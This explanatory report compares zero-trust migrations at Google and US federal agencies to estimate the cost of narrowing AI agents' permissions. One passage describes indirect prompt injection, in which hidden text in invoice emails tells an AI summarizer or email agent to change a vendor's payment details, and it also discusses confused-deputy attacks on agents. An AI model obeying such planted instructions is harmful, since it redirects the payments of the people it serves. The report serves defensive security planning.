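# What zero-trust migrations show about the cost of restricting AI agents

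## Zero trust, least privilege and AI agents

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which an organization judges each access request by who is asking and in what circumstances, and never grants access just because the request comes from inside its own network. It replaces the trusted network, an older design that let any connected user reach most internal systems. Google, US civilian agencies, the US Defense Department and Microsoft have each spent years withdrawing that older kind of access from their own staff and machines.

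AI agents are programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as files, databases and web services. Companies and public bodies are now giving these agents access to their systems, often with more permissions than their tasks need. Cutting those permissions back takes money and working time, and few organizations have done it for long. Many more have restricted their employees' permissions through zero-trust migrations, which are therefore the obvious source for an estimate of the money and time needed, provided employees and agents are similar enough to compare.

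### Principals and permissions

A principal is any person, device, program or agent that can ask a system for access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that security engineers still cite, calls it "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Authentication establishes that a principal is who it claims to be, and authorization determines what it may do.

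Suppose a company receives its suppliers' invoices in a shared mailbox and pays them through a payment system. A clerk signs in with a password and a code from her phone, which authenticates her. Authorization determines what she may do next. The company could let her look up an invoice but not change a supplier's bank details or release a payment. A program that copies invoices into the payment system every night needs an identity too, and its account, key or token is called a non-human identity.

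Now the company adds an AI agent to answer suppliers' questions about their invoices. The agent reads the mailbox, looks up the invoice in the payment system and replies. To get it running quickly, the company lets it use the clerk's account, so it can do everything she can, including changing bank details and releasing payments, though its job requires neither.

### Why one stolen laptop exposes so much

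Under the trusted-network design, a company puts most of its security effort into the network's edge. A firewall keeps strangers out, and staff who connect from the office, or from home through an encrypted link, can then reach a wide range of systems. Ambient privilege is access that a principal has by default, without asking for it or receiving it for a purpose.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an airport to explain the weakness. Passengers pass through one security checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area beyond it counts as trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who are already through.

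An attacker who takes over a receptionist's laptop at the invoice company is in the same position. The receptionist doesn't need the payment system, but her laptop can connect to it. The attacker can try passwords there, look for an unpatched flaw, or break into the clerk's machine and use the clerk's permissions. Security engineers call this lateral movement, and Rose and colleagues count it among the biggest challenges for federal agencies. A firewall at the edge of the network does little to detect it, and can't protect staff who work elsewhere or systems that the company rents in the cloud.

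### Least privilege and zero trust

Least privilege is the rule that a principal gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a permission. Under this rule, standing access, meaning permission that stays in force when no task is using it, is a fault to correct.

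Saltzer and Schroeder's article also contains two other principles that zero trust later adopted. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults means that a principal has no access until a rule grants some. They defend this default by arguing that a mistake in a list of permissions usually locks out someone who then complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in, perhaps unnoticed. The argument is a good one, but under this default the errors of a well-designed system fall on people who are trying to work.

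They also saw that taking access away is harder than never granting it. If an owner revokes a permission while someone is using it, this "may severely disrupt the user". If the owner waits for that person to finish, sensitive data stays exposed. Anyone running a migration faces some version of this choice.

Zero trust applies these principles across a whole organization and assumes that an attacker is already inside. The Jericho Forum publicized the case against trust based on network location in 2004, before John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of concepts for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". In practice, "users log into applications, not into networks", according to the draft *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2021) from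 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for US federal agencies. Permission to use one system does not carry over to another. Each decision depends on the current state of the requester and the device, and can change during a session.

All principals are untrusted in such a system. This means that the system checks every request the clerk makes, regardless of where she is or how well she has behaved before, and doesn't imply any suspicion of her.

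### One request from start to finish

Say the clerk wants to open a supplier's record. Her request goes to an enforcement point, a component such as a proxy that stands in front of the payment system and lets requests through or blocks them. There the system checks her identity and her laptop's. The policy engine then compares the request with the company's rules, taking into account whether the laptop has its latest security updates, the time and place of the request, the clerk's usual pattern of work, and reports of current attacks. It grants or refuses access and logs the decision.

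In the design that Rose and colleagues describe, a policy administrator (also software) carries out the decision. It issues a credential for that session only and configures the enforcement point to open the connection. The enforcement point monitors the connection and closes it when the work is over, or sooner if the policy engine withdraws its approval. Human administrators later use the logs to correct the rules.

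With this in place, the receptionist's stolen laptop should no longer reach the payment system, but the clerk's still might. In an example from Rose and colleagues, an attacker with both the credentials and the computer of a human resources employee may still be able to open the employee database, because the rules allow that employee in. Unusual patterns of use may reveal the attacker. But zero trust is much better at limiting what a compromised principal can reach than at preventing misuse of access the principal properly holds, and that kind of misuse is the main worry with AI agents.

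### What changes when the principal is an AI agent

Software has acted under its own accounts for well over a decade. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) say in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that the new development is systems that make decisions and act on them with limited human supervision.

An engineer can read the code of the nightly copying program and list the permissions it needs. Nobody can do that for the invoice agent, because it chooses its own steps. It might answer one supplier's question with a single lookup but need two years of correspondence and a contract in a shared folder to answer another. Booth and colleagues leave open how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". In practice, the company can grant broad permissions and accept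 the risk, or grant narrow ones that will sometimes prevent the agent from finishing a task.

Using the clerk's login for the agent makes matters worse, because the payment system cannot distinguish the two and the log records the agent's actions under her name. She could always have redirected a payment, but she handles a limited number of emails a day and would lose her job over it. The agent has the same power every time it opens a message. Booth and colleagues propose a project whose aims include finding ways to distinguish agents from people and to link each agent to the person it acts for.

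Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that an AI model will read, so that the model follows them instead of doing its task. The injection is indirect when the text reaches the model through an email, a document or a web page. The attack works because a model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and does not reliably distinguish between them.

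Criminals already try prompt injection in invoice emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Barracuda that includes an invoice email with hidden text. The text instructed an AI summarizer to add a false priority action, a change to the vendor's payment details. Attackers hide such text in HTML comments, invisible lettering or zero-width characters, so a human reader sees an ordinary message. Later the same month, Sublime Security, another email security firm, published a report on an invoice fraud campaign with injections aimed at email agents. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it analyzed was. In Barracuda's invoice example, an employee still had to send the money, but an agent with the employee's permissions could change the payment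 details without her.

### The confused deputy

The older name for this weakness comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the operators allowed it to write to files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing information.

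The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy traces the fault to a program that draws authority from two sources and cannot keep them apart. He adds that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler an extra permission.

Writers on AI agents use "confused deputy" in a narrow and a wide sense, and the remedy depends on which sense is meant. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the narrow sense, in which a confused deputy attack occurs when an agent fetches a resource that it is permitted to access but the user is not. At the invoice company, a salesperson with no access to the payment system might ask the agent what a rival's favorite supplier charges, and get an answer. The remedy is for the agent to act with the permissions of whoever is asking.

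That cure does nothing about the poisoned invoice. The agent is working for the clerk, and the clerk does have permission to change bank details, so the formula finds nothing wrong. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) uses the wider sense, which covers any agent that a malicious prompt manipulates into privileged actions, and recommends narrowly scoped permissions to limit the harm. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) likewise calls for permissions scoped to each task, on the ground that traditional access controls will not stop agents from misusing legitimate ones. (Anthropic sells both agents and security products.)

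For the invoice agent, this would mean permission only to read invoices, look up payments and send replies. A hidden instruction to change bank details would then fail at the enforcement point, even if the model tried to follow it. An instruction to copy another supplier's invoice into a reply might still succeed, since the job requires both reading and replying. Mascellino reports that Barracuda also advises requiring human approval for payments and vendor changes.

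NIST has not finished any guidance for companies on this. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In November 2026, the project's page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of the comments and an invitation to send more.

### Five kinds of cost

Restricting a principal, human or not, burdens an organization in five ways. Rose and colleagues touch on all five in their migration advice but don't quantify them.

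An *inventory* is the record of which principals, devices, systems and permissions exist and who owns them. Rose and colleagues want it in place before any migration begins, but warn that a complete one may be impossible. When a policy engine has too little information, it refuses the request and some business process fails. This is especially likely with systems that a department set up without telling the IT staff. At the invoice company, somebody would first have to discover that the agent runs under the clerk's account.

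*Integration* is the work of connecting each system to the new checks. Rose and colleagues expect that moving an existing workflow will probably require at least a partial redesign, and that organizations may have to move one business process at a time. Some older databases cannot communicate with a gateway, so the organization has to put one gateway around a whole group of systems and accept coarser protection. If the payment system has only one kind of login, with full access, the company cannot give the agent read-only access until someone builds it.

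An *exception* is a recorded permission to keep using old, broader access after the new rule applies. Exceptions accumulate in the long tail, the many unusual systems and workflows that the standard solution does not fit. Granting an exception takes a signature, but keeping it takes continuing work. OMB's draft, for example, allowed agencies to use weaker forms of login only with the chief information officer's approval, sufficient monitoring and periodic reconsideration. Meanwhile, the organization runs the old design alongside the new one, which Rose and colleagues expect most enterprises to do indefinitely.

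*Lost working time* results from rules that refuse legitimate requests or add steps to a task. Few sets of rules are complete at the first attempt, so Rose and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the system lets most requests through and administrators compare the logs with the policy. This disrupts staff less but leaves the company exposed for longer. With an agent, the company loses time when the agent waits for a person to approve a step or when a restriction makes a task fail, an effect that researchers have begun to measure. People who must approve many actions tend to stop checking them, which is known as approval fatigue. The approvals then still delay the work but add little safety.

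*Yearly operation* covers reading logs, correcting wrong decisions, updating the inventory and paying for licenses after the migration. New devices, major software updates and reorganizations can also require reviewing the rules. Agents will probably raise these costs, since creating an agent is much easier than hiring an employee.

Few organizations publish their migration budgets. OMB's 2021 draft had agencies submit cost estimates to OMB itself, and companies have little reason to disclose theirs. Much of the available evidence therefore covers how many years a migration took, how many people worked on it, and what share of users or systems it reached. Converting these figures into money requires assumptions about what those people earned and how much of their time the migration took, and a different assumption can easily double the estimate.

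## How Google moved its staff off a trusted network

BeyondCorp is Google's name for its zero-trust design and for the project that moved its staff onto it. Few companies have documented such a migration as fully. The people who ran it published a series of articles from 2014 to 2018 and another in 2023. They are frank about what went wrong, but they published no budget.

Google's own pages differ by a year on when the work began. The project's page, *A new approach to enterprise security*, gives the dates "2011–present", while *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017) puts the start in 2010. The better date for the project itself seems to be 2011, since Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019) also write in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* that the trouble with the old design had become clear by 2011.

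In late 2009 Google suffered a major attack, Operation Aurora, which its president of global affairs later told as a story about how "we got it wrong" (Walker, 2022). Tishbi and colleagues list more ordinary reasons for moving staff off the trusted network. Employees in a Google office could connect directly to internal services, but at home or in a hotel they first had to start a virtual private network (VPN), which makes an encrypted link into the company network. More and more staff worked outside the office, and VPNs were awkward on phones. Some contractors worked inside the office but needed only a few systems. People also regularly brought vulnerable or compromised laptops onto the trusted network.

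Google's stated mission was to let every employee work from any network without a VPN. Staff therefore had something to gain from the change, which is not true of most security projects.

### A request under the new design

*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes an engineer opening Google's code-review tool from a coffee shop. Her request goes to the access proxy, which enforces access rules between the public internet and the company's internal web applications. Her laptop presents a digital certificate that identifies it, and she signs in with a password and another proof of identity. A policy engine then checks on every request that she belongs to the engineering group and that her laptop is in good standing and has a high enough trust level.

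The same thing happens when she returns to her desk at Google. The office network now connects her laptop to very little besides the internet and a few basic services. Google calls this the unprivileged network, and it calls the older one, with direct access to the servers, the privileged network. In the migration, Google moved laptops and workstations from the privileged network to the unprivileged one while making sure people could still work.

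### An inventory that can lock people out

The policy engine relies entirely on the company's records to determine whether a laptop can be trusted. Google sorts its devices into tiers. According to *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), a laptop without some minor updates may drop to an intermediate tier and lose access to some business applications. If it lacks a critical update, it may reach only the services that repair it, and a stolen laptop can reach nothing.

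Google at first used four access tiers. Security engineers liked the precision, but Google (2019) admitted that employees couldn't work out which tier they needed for the systems they used. The company settled on three tiers for the vast majority of devices.

To assign the tiers, Google built a device inventory that combined over 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day. Software reported some of the data automatically, such as a laptop's operating system version or its last security scan. IT staff maintained other data by hand, such as the name of a laptop's owner.

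The hard part was deciding which records described the same machine. The purchasing records listed a laptop's asset number and serial number. The system that stored disk encryption keys identified the laptop by its hard drive's serial number, the certificate system by a certificate fingerprint, and the network equipment by its network card's address. Nothing in these records connected them, so Google's software could merge them only when a program on the laptop reported several of the identifiers together.

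Repairs added to the confusion because technicians replaced hard drives and motherboards and sometimes moved parts between machines. One record could then combine data from two laptops, and someone might have to inspect both by hand to separate the data. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (McDonald and Harl, 2019) reports further trouble from printed labels that did not match the number stored in the hardware and from serial numbers that appeared more than once in the fleet.

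Under BeyondCorp, such mistakes stop people from working, whereas on a trusted network they are mostly a bookkeeping nuisance. Suppose a technician replaces the motherboard in an accountant's laptop and nobody updates the record. The data about the laptop is now inconsistent, and Osborn and colleagues give consistent data from all sources as an example of what Google might require for a high level of trust. The laptop drops to a lower tier and the proxy blocks its access to the finance system, though the accountant has done nothing wrong and may not know what happened.

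Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock out hundreds or thousands of employees. *Fleet management at scale* (Mackness and Lucas, 2017) reports that Google had nearly a quarter of a million laptops and workstations, so errors in 1% of the records would affect about 2,500 machines. A bug in the rules could also lock out employees whose machines have correct records. Google therefore tests rule changes on small groups of devices and recommends an alarm for when too many machines gain or lose trust at once.

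Google audited its entire fleet before it introduced BeyondCorp and ran smaller audits afterwards. It replaced much of the manual data entry with barcode scanners and digital manifests, and it stopped technicians from installing an operating system on a new machine until the machine's record was correct. It made each device's certificate its lasting identifier. If a certificate turns up on a different machine, the software detects the mismatch and lowers the trust tier.

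The work had benefits beyond access control. A larger share of the fleet had current security updates, and engineers found services still running that Google had supposedly shut down. But Osborn and colleagues don't report how many people worked on the inventory. Some must have been needed permanently, since every purchase and repair can introduce a new error into it.

### Rehearsing the move

Google built the unprivileged network in its final, restricted form and moved devices onto it as they became ready. A laptop whose user still depended on an old application could stay on the privileged network without holding up anyone else. Google had also considered restricting the privileged network itself, blocking direct access to one server or application at a time. Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Migrating to BeyondCorp* that this would have been hard to coordinate and would have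 put more of the staff's work at risk.

A network has to identify laptops before it can treat them differently. Google used 802.1x, a standard that requires a device to identify itself before it can connect through a switch or wireless access point. A central server then assigned each device to a network. Google needed a system to issue certificates, tools to install them on each operating system, and new settings on switches throughout the company. To avoid disruption, it gave the central server rules that copied the existing assignments, ran it alongside the old system and compared the results. Google switched to the new server only when few differences remained.

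Peck and colleagues write that this layer took years to deploy fully. Several more years passed before the server could use the inventory's trust tiers. The groundwork took much longer than later moving most of the laptops, though Google also did a lot of other work during that time.

Before moving employees to the unprivileged network, Google also used a simulator to find out what would stop working there. Engineers converted the new network's access rules into firewall rules for each operating system and installed a traffic monitor on employees' machines. While a laptop was still on the privileged network, the monitor compared its traffic with the new rules. In logging mode, the monitor recorded connections that the new network would have blocked but let them through, while in enforcement mode it blocked them. If enforcement stopped an employee from working, they could switch it off, which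 was much quicker than changing the laptop's network assignment.

The logs recorded both ends of each forbidden connection, so Google could see which user would have a problem and which service would cause it. Engineers also analyzed a sample of the traffic passing through the company's network equipment. Using both sources, they could start repairing an application before its users noticed a problem.

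Ward and Beyer give the thresholds from 2014:

1. Google chose a group of candidates by job, location or type of work, and ran the simulator in logging mode.
2. It looked for users and devices with more than 99.9% of their traffic permitted under the new rules for 30 days in a row.
3. It turned on enforcement for those with more than 99.99% permitted over that period.
4. After 30 successful days of enforcement, it recorded the result in the inventory, and the device could join the unprivileged network the next time it connected.

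At 99.99%, no more than one unit of traffic in ten thousand may fail. That is strict, but it doesn't account for the importance of the task. A finance employee who uses an old program only to close the books each quarter could pass both 30-day tests and discover the problem later. The method also assumes that someone's work next month will resemble this month's, which is reasonable for most employees but less so for an AI agent that chooses its own steps.

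### Half the fleet within a year

While the simulator tested the laptops, teams had to put their internal applications behind the access proxy. Ward and Beyer describe a gradual change. At first, staff connected to an application directly in the office and by VPN elsewhere. Google then let people outside the office connect through the proxy while those in the office still connected directly, and finally sent everyone through the proxy. For many web applications, the last step required only a new entry in the directory that translates web addresses into machine locations.

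No single team could have configured every application. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) reports that Google let each application's owners write their own part of the proxy's configuration, which cut the time to set up a service to minutes. That time covers only the proxy setup. Some owners also had to change how their application checked users' identities, and all of them had to test it. Teams throughout the company did this work, so even a complete budget for the BeyondCorp team would have left much of it out.

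Google ran separate projects to change some old habits. Many engineers kept their files on shared servers, using a protocol that lacked the encryption and authentication Google now wanted. Google moved those files to local disks with automatic backup to the cloud, and replaced other shared folders with Google Drive or similar tools. Computer-aided design programs depended so heavily on the file servers that they needed special solutions before their users could move.

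Once the browser-based applications were behind the proxy, Google started an automatic process that analyzed devices, verified that they were ready and moved them. Within a year, it had moved over 50% of the fleet, which would be well over 100,000 computers if the fleet was already close to its 2017 size. These devices were the easy ones to move because the process selected those whose users didn't need the old network, so the speed of this first half is a poor guide to how long the rest would take.

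The careful approach also had a flaw. A new laptop had no traffic history, so Google placed it on the privileged network by default. Employees who had not yet moved could keep using old applications and even build new ones that needed direct access, which gave some of them new reasons to stay on the privileged network while Google was moving others off it.

After fixing the most heavily used applications, Google went office by office and assigned every device to the unprivileged network, unless the user's job involved an application it had not yet fixed. Peck and colleagues write that Google had previously proved that users would succeed before moving them, and that the new policy was "Assume the user will be successful and migrate their devices."

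This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. It stopped the people who had moved from forming new dependencies, but it also meant that employees were the ones who discovered what Google had overlooked. Google could accept this because the simulator had already exposed most of the problems and its support staff were prepared for the rest.

### Support calls and the productivity estimate

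Google began with a small pilot near the project team and expanded to offices that had local experts. It trained selected support technicians early and gave them extra permissions so they could get people working again. Google emailed each employee due to move a timeline and also provided laptop stickers. Anyone with urgent work could use a web page to postpone the move.

As the BeyondCorp rollout grew, its share of the issues that Google's technical support handled fell from 0.8% to 0.3% by 2017. Peck and colleagues also report that it caused 30% fewer support issues than similar internal IT changes.

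These are good results, and they are among the few numbers on disruption from any large migration. But they cover only the people who asked for help. They exclude the time employees spent on pages Google had built to let them solve their own problems. The percentages also don't show how long a typical problem took to resolve.

Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues (2017) report in *BeyondCorp 5* that the proxy returned about 12 million "access denied" pages a day for web traffic alone. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 61,814 full-time employees at the end of 2015, so this comes to well over a hundred refusals per employee per day. People can't have caused most of these by hand. Automated programs probably account for a large part, and outsiders may too, since anyone on the internet can send a request to the proxy.

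Even an experienced engineer might need several minutes to work out why the system had refused a request, so Google built a portal that replays the request, finds the rule responsible and explains it in plain language. If an employee needs to be in a certain group, the portal names the group and links to the page where she can ask to join. The explanations could also help an attacker, so the portal hides some details depending on who is asking and from which device.

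Peck and colleagues write that, by their "rough estimates", the productivity gains from BeyondCorp "easily outweigh" the cost of implementing it. They give no figure for the gains or the cost and don't show the calculation. They had also built the system, and Google had begun selling parts of it to other companies in March 2017, a few months before they published.

The estimate may still be right. The gains came mainly from remote work, because employees no longer had to start a VPN and Google had fewer VPN connections to support. Saving each person a few minutes a week adds up in a company of that size. But restricting AI agents doesn't remove a comparable inconvenience, so a company that does it should not expect the same gain to cover the cost of the work.

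### The applications that would not move

Ward and Beyer predicted in 2014 that a long tail of work would take some time to move. Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues describe how that work went in *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (2023). They write in the abstract that "the last 20%" of the migration required disproportionate effort. They don't define the 20% or report how much effort it took, so this is an experienced team's description, not a measurement.

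The access proxy handles web traffic, and most of the troublesome applications came from other companies and did not work well with it. Some used web traffic but could not easily present the laptop's certificate. Others needed direct connections to several servers over older protocols, and others admitted users by network address. Peck and colleagues mention programs that fetch their licenses from a server over a non-web connection, and programs that assume a shared network folder.

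Proxies slowed down even software that worked correctly with them. A request sent through a proxy takes longer than one sent straight to a server in the same building, especially if the proxy is far away. Teams that moved large files or needed fast responses noticed the delay. Google could not justify installing extra proxies around the world for a few small groups.

According to Gonçalves and colleagues, some of this work supported financial operations and the physical security of Google's buildings. Several of the applications had many users but no official company support. They had "accidentally worked" only because the privileged network gave everyone broad access.

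Gonçalves and colleagues draw a lesson that applies beyond Google: "When ambient privilege exists, expect systems and users to become dependent on it." Nobody has to request such access, so the company has no record of who relies on it. An employee may install a program that connects to a server without telling anyone, and her colleagues copy her. Years later a department relies on the program, but no one is responsible for changing it, and the security team learns of it only when the company removes the access.

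As a result, the longer a company leaves broad access in place while it plans a migration, the more it will have to migrate when it starts. The same could happen if a company gives an AI agent a clerk's full permissions, the agent begins to use some that nobody meant it to need, and the company comes to rely on the results.

### How exceptions became permanent

Google could not stop its financial operations while engineers looked for solutions, so it let the people affected stay on the privileged network. Full-time employees could grant themselves an exception by choosing from a list of work that Google knew to be incompatible. Gonçalves and colleagues explain that individual approval was not feasible with so many employees. Temporary workers and vendors had to apply through their manager. Support teams could request new categories of exception as new kinds of work arose.

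Google made another kind of exception in the unprivileged network itself. It opened direct routes for printing, SSH (a protocol for controlling another computer over an encrypted connection) and the chat servers that engineers used in emergencies. Every device on the network could use these routes, including a compromised one, whereas an exception for one employee exposes the company only through that person's machines.

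Peck and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Google allowed temporary openings of this sort only when a service had a concrete plan for replacing them. But the printer, SSH and chat openings lasted much longer than Google had expected. Almost everyone used them, so it was hard to find one executive who would take responsibility for closing them.

Gonçalves and colleagues report that management support for the remaining work waned after the initial rollout succeeded. The long-tail solutions were underfunded, and Google shut down the data pipeline that had shown which work depended on the privileged network.

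They don't explain why managers lost interest, but it is easy to guess. Most employees had already moved and could work from anywhere, so the visible benefits had arrived. The remaining applications were awkward and spread over so many departments that no single executive could order all of those departments to change. Fixing each application would take real work and please few people outside the security team.

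The number of people with exceptions grew. They belonged to broad groups of a few dozen to several thousand users. Without the pipeline, the BeyondCorp team understood less and less about what these users needed, and Google was in effect permitting dependencies it was no longer trying to discover.

The published accounts of exceptions don't fully agree. Osborn and colleagues wrote in 2016 that software enforced an owner and an expiration date for each exception. In 2023, Gonçalves and colleagues described exceptions that dragged on, and listed expiration dates and a responsible support team among the lessons learned. The 2016 passage concerns exceptions for which service owners were accountable, so the later problems may have arisen mostly with exceptions that employees held. People may also have kept renewing their exceptions. King, Janosko and colleagues (2018) wrote in *BeyondCorp* that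 if someone perpetually renews an exception, the control is not working, and the company should redesign it or reconsider its purpose.

Google did make expiration work for VPN access. Software monitored what each VPN user connected to. Anyone who went 45 days without using a service that actually required the VPN got an email saying their access would end in 30 days. Unless they used such a service in the meantime, they got another warning a week before the deadline and then lost access. Managers didn't have to judge who needed the VPN, because the logs showed who had used it for these services. Gonçalves and colleagues recommend handling exceptions the same way wherever a company has the necessary logs.

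### The second effort

When the COVID-19 pandemic closed Google's offices, the company had to find a way to support staff at home who depended on the privileged network, which existed only inside those offices. Some could control their office workstations remotely, but for others no suitable hardware was available at short notice.

Many of them turned to the company VPN, which Google had spent years trying to retire. It was familiar and available worldwide, and it preserved the network-based access their applications needed. During 2020 and 2021, support teams worked with security staff to adapt the VPN's rules for these employees. Google then withdrew their access to the privileged network and required them to use the VPN even when they were back in the office.

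This did not bring Google closer to zero trust, since a VPN still grants access because of a network connection. Gonçalves and colleagues call it a compromise and defend it on practical grounds. The VPN allowed only traffic that its rules permitted, and each permitted flow had a known owner. Nobody could come to depend on other traffic by accident, so the long tail stopped growing even where Google had no permanent solution. The rules were also a starting point for narrower access.

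That narrower solution was what Google calls a microsegmented VPN. It can carry almost any kind of traffic, like an ordinary VPN, but connects each user only to a set of servers chosen in advance, and it applies the same access checks as the rest of BeyondCorp. Google used it for applications that nothing else would fit. For the common cases it preferred simpler, specialized replacements:

| What people needed | Why the web proxy was not enough | What Google provided |
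|---|---|---|
| Simple command-line web tools | They could not present the laptop's certificate | A small proxy on the laptop that adds the credentials |
| Older programs with a single fixed connection | They expected to reach the server directly | An encrypted SSH tunnel |
| Programs with many or unpredictable connections | They did not use web traffic | An encrypted tunnel, and later the microsegmented VPN |
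| Printing | Laptops connected directly to printers | A cloud printing service that works over the web |
| SSH between corporate networks | Some work needed high bandwidth | An SSH proxy built by Google |
| Emergency chat | It had to remain available in a disaster | Chat servers behind the access proxy, compatible with recovery plans |

Besides solving the technical problems, Google had to identify the remaining users and persuade them to change. It assembled a team of security engineers, reliability engineers, support specialists, change managers and program managers. The team worked with one group of users at a time. It looked for the support team or experts who knew the group's work, agreed on a replacement with them, tested it, and then moved the users over several days.

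Each user received a date in advance, with instructions. Users could opt out if the replacement didn't work for them, but they had to describe what they were trying to do and, if possible, name someone who supported the work. Each opt-out expired on a stated date. Google had learned very little from the earlier exceptions, but the opt-outs gave it the information it had lost when it shut down the pipeline, while still keeping people productive. They led the team to what Gonçalves and colleagues call "the long tail of the long tail".

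The team announced deadlines months ahead and gave support teams a standard way to appeal to senior management, which several used to get more time. Some sizable groups had no official support, and they used the same process to find a team that would take responsibility for their software. Directors and vice presidents who had volunteered or served as security champions helped publicize the program, and the team sent a monthly status report. Small groups got less attention because there weren't enough staff. The team tried to find an expert for them, told them the deadline and offered short consultations.

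Gonçalves and colleagues write that a "wait it out" strategy, in which the security team hopes that others will modernize their systems on their own, won't produce full-scale change. Google tried something close to this for a time, and the number of exceptions rose.

By June 2023, twelve years after the start, Google had closed the three network-wide openings and moved its employees off the privileged network. Some specialized work still ran over the VPN, pending a better solution. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a "near decade-long push" after the 2014 article, which gives about the same end date. A few privileged connections will probably remain permanently. Google (2019) explained in its post on migrating services that engineers need some way to maintain the network itself and to get in during an outage.

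### How typical was Google?

Google's applications were unusually easy to move. It had started as a web company and built most of its internal tools for the browser, on much the same systems as its public services. Most of those tools were already inventoried and ran on standard, central infrastructure, so a new directory entry was often enough to move one. Peck and colleagues call Google "somewhat unique in the industry" in its preference for browser-based applications. At a hospital or a manufacturer with decades of specialized software, many more of the applications would resemble Google's long tail.

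Google also had many engineers. At the end of 2015, 23,336 of Alphabet's 61,814 employees worked in research and development. Only some of them worked on BeyondCorp, but the company had people who could write a network simulator, an access proxy, several kinds of encrypted tunnel and a portal to explain why access was refused. Application owners at Google could usually change their own code, whereas most companies buy their software and must wait for the vendor to change it.

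Other differences favor companies that migrated later. Google had little to copy when it began, and Tishbi and colleagues call it "uncharted territory". It spent part of its twelve years inventing tools that a company can now buy, from Google among others. Google's size also made the migration harder. A firm with 500 laptops can correct its inventory by checking each one, and it can often find the owner of an unfamiliar application by asking around the office.

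A company can't buy knowledge of its own dependencies. Google had good records, skilled staff and a simulator on its employees' machines, but during the last stage it still found applications that no one had known about.

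## US civilian agencies under a government-wide deadline

Google set its own pace, but US civilian agencies had less than three years. In January 2022 OMB, the White House budget office, issued its final strategy as memorandum M-22-09, which required agencies to meet a list of security goals by September 30, 2024, the end of fiscal year 2024. OMB had published a draft in September 2021, after an executive order that May required agencies to plan a move to zero trust. The Defense Department has its own program, with a deadline in 2027.

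The 2024 deadline applied only to the first steps. OMB called the strategy a starting point and expected the full change to be a "multi-year journey", so an agency could meet every goal on time and still have much of the migration left to do.

### The goals for 2024

The draft, which explains the goals at length, sorts them into five areas:

- Identity: staff sign in to their applications with one agency-wide identity and a second proof that a fake website cannot capture, such as a smart card or security key.
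- Devices: the government has a complete inventory of every device it operates or authorizes for work, and can detect and respond to attacks on those devices.
- Networks: agencies encrypt web traffic and address lookups inside their own networks, and begin dividing those networks around their applications.
- Applications: agencies treat every application as if it were connected to the internet, test it rigorously and welcome reports of flaws from outsiders.
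- Data: agencies categorize their data, monitor access to the sensitive part and keep logs across the whole organization.

The goals all had the same deadline but differed a great deal in difficulty. An agency can order security keys and hand them out, but to complete an inventory it has to gather information scattered among its own offices.

At least one requirement made life easier for staff. OMB told agencies to stop requiring people to change their passwords regularly or include special characters, because both rules lead to weaker passwords in practice.

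The draft's identity goals cover staff, contractors, partners and members of the public, but set no target for the accounts that software uses. That choice was understandable in 2021, when stolen passwords were the urgent problem, but an agency could meet the goals without looking closely at those accounts.

The draft gave agencies 30 days to name someone to lead the work and 60 days to send OMB a plan and a budget estimate. For the first year, agencies were to move money from other purposes or apply to sources such as the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal IT projects. Steven Hernandez, the Education Department's chief information security officer, said that many federal cybersecurity goals arrive as unfunded mandates, according to FCW's *How the TMF helps agencies pave the way toward zero trust* (2022). When an agency funds such a goal by postponing another project, the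 delay is a real loss that will not appear in any zero-trust budget.

### Two measures of progress

In September 2024, weeks before the deadline, federal chief information officer Clare Martorana said the 24 largest agencies were "all in the high 90 percent range", according to an October report in the trade publication MeriTalk. She said the completion rate across all agencies had risen from 81% to 87%, but didn't explain exactly what the percentages measured.

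The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published a much less favorable count on November 18, 2026. *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) compares the zero-trust plans of 22 large civilian agencies with selected OMB and NIST guidance on zero trust and IT project planning, and also draws on interviews with officials. As of August 2026, five agencies had addressed the guidance and 17 had not fully done so. GAO made 40 recommendations to those 17 agencies. Thirteen agreed with theirs, and four neither agreed nor disagreed.

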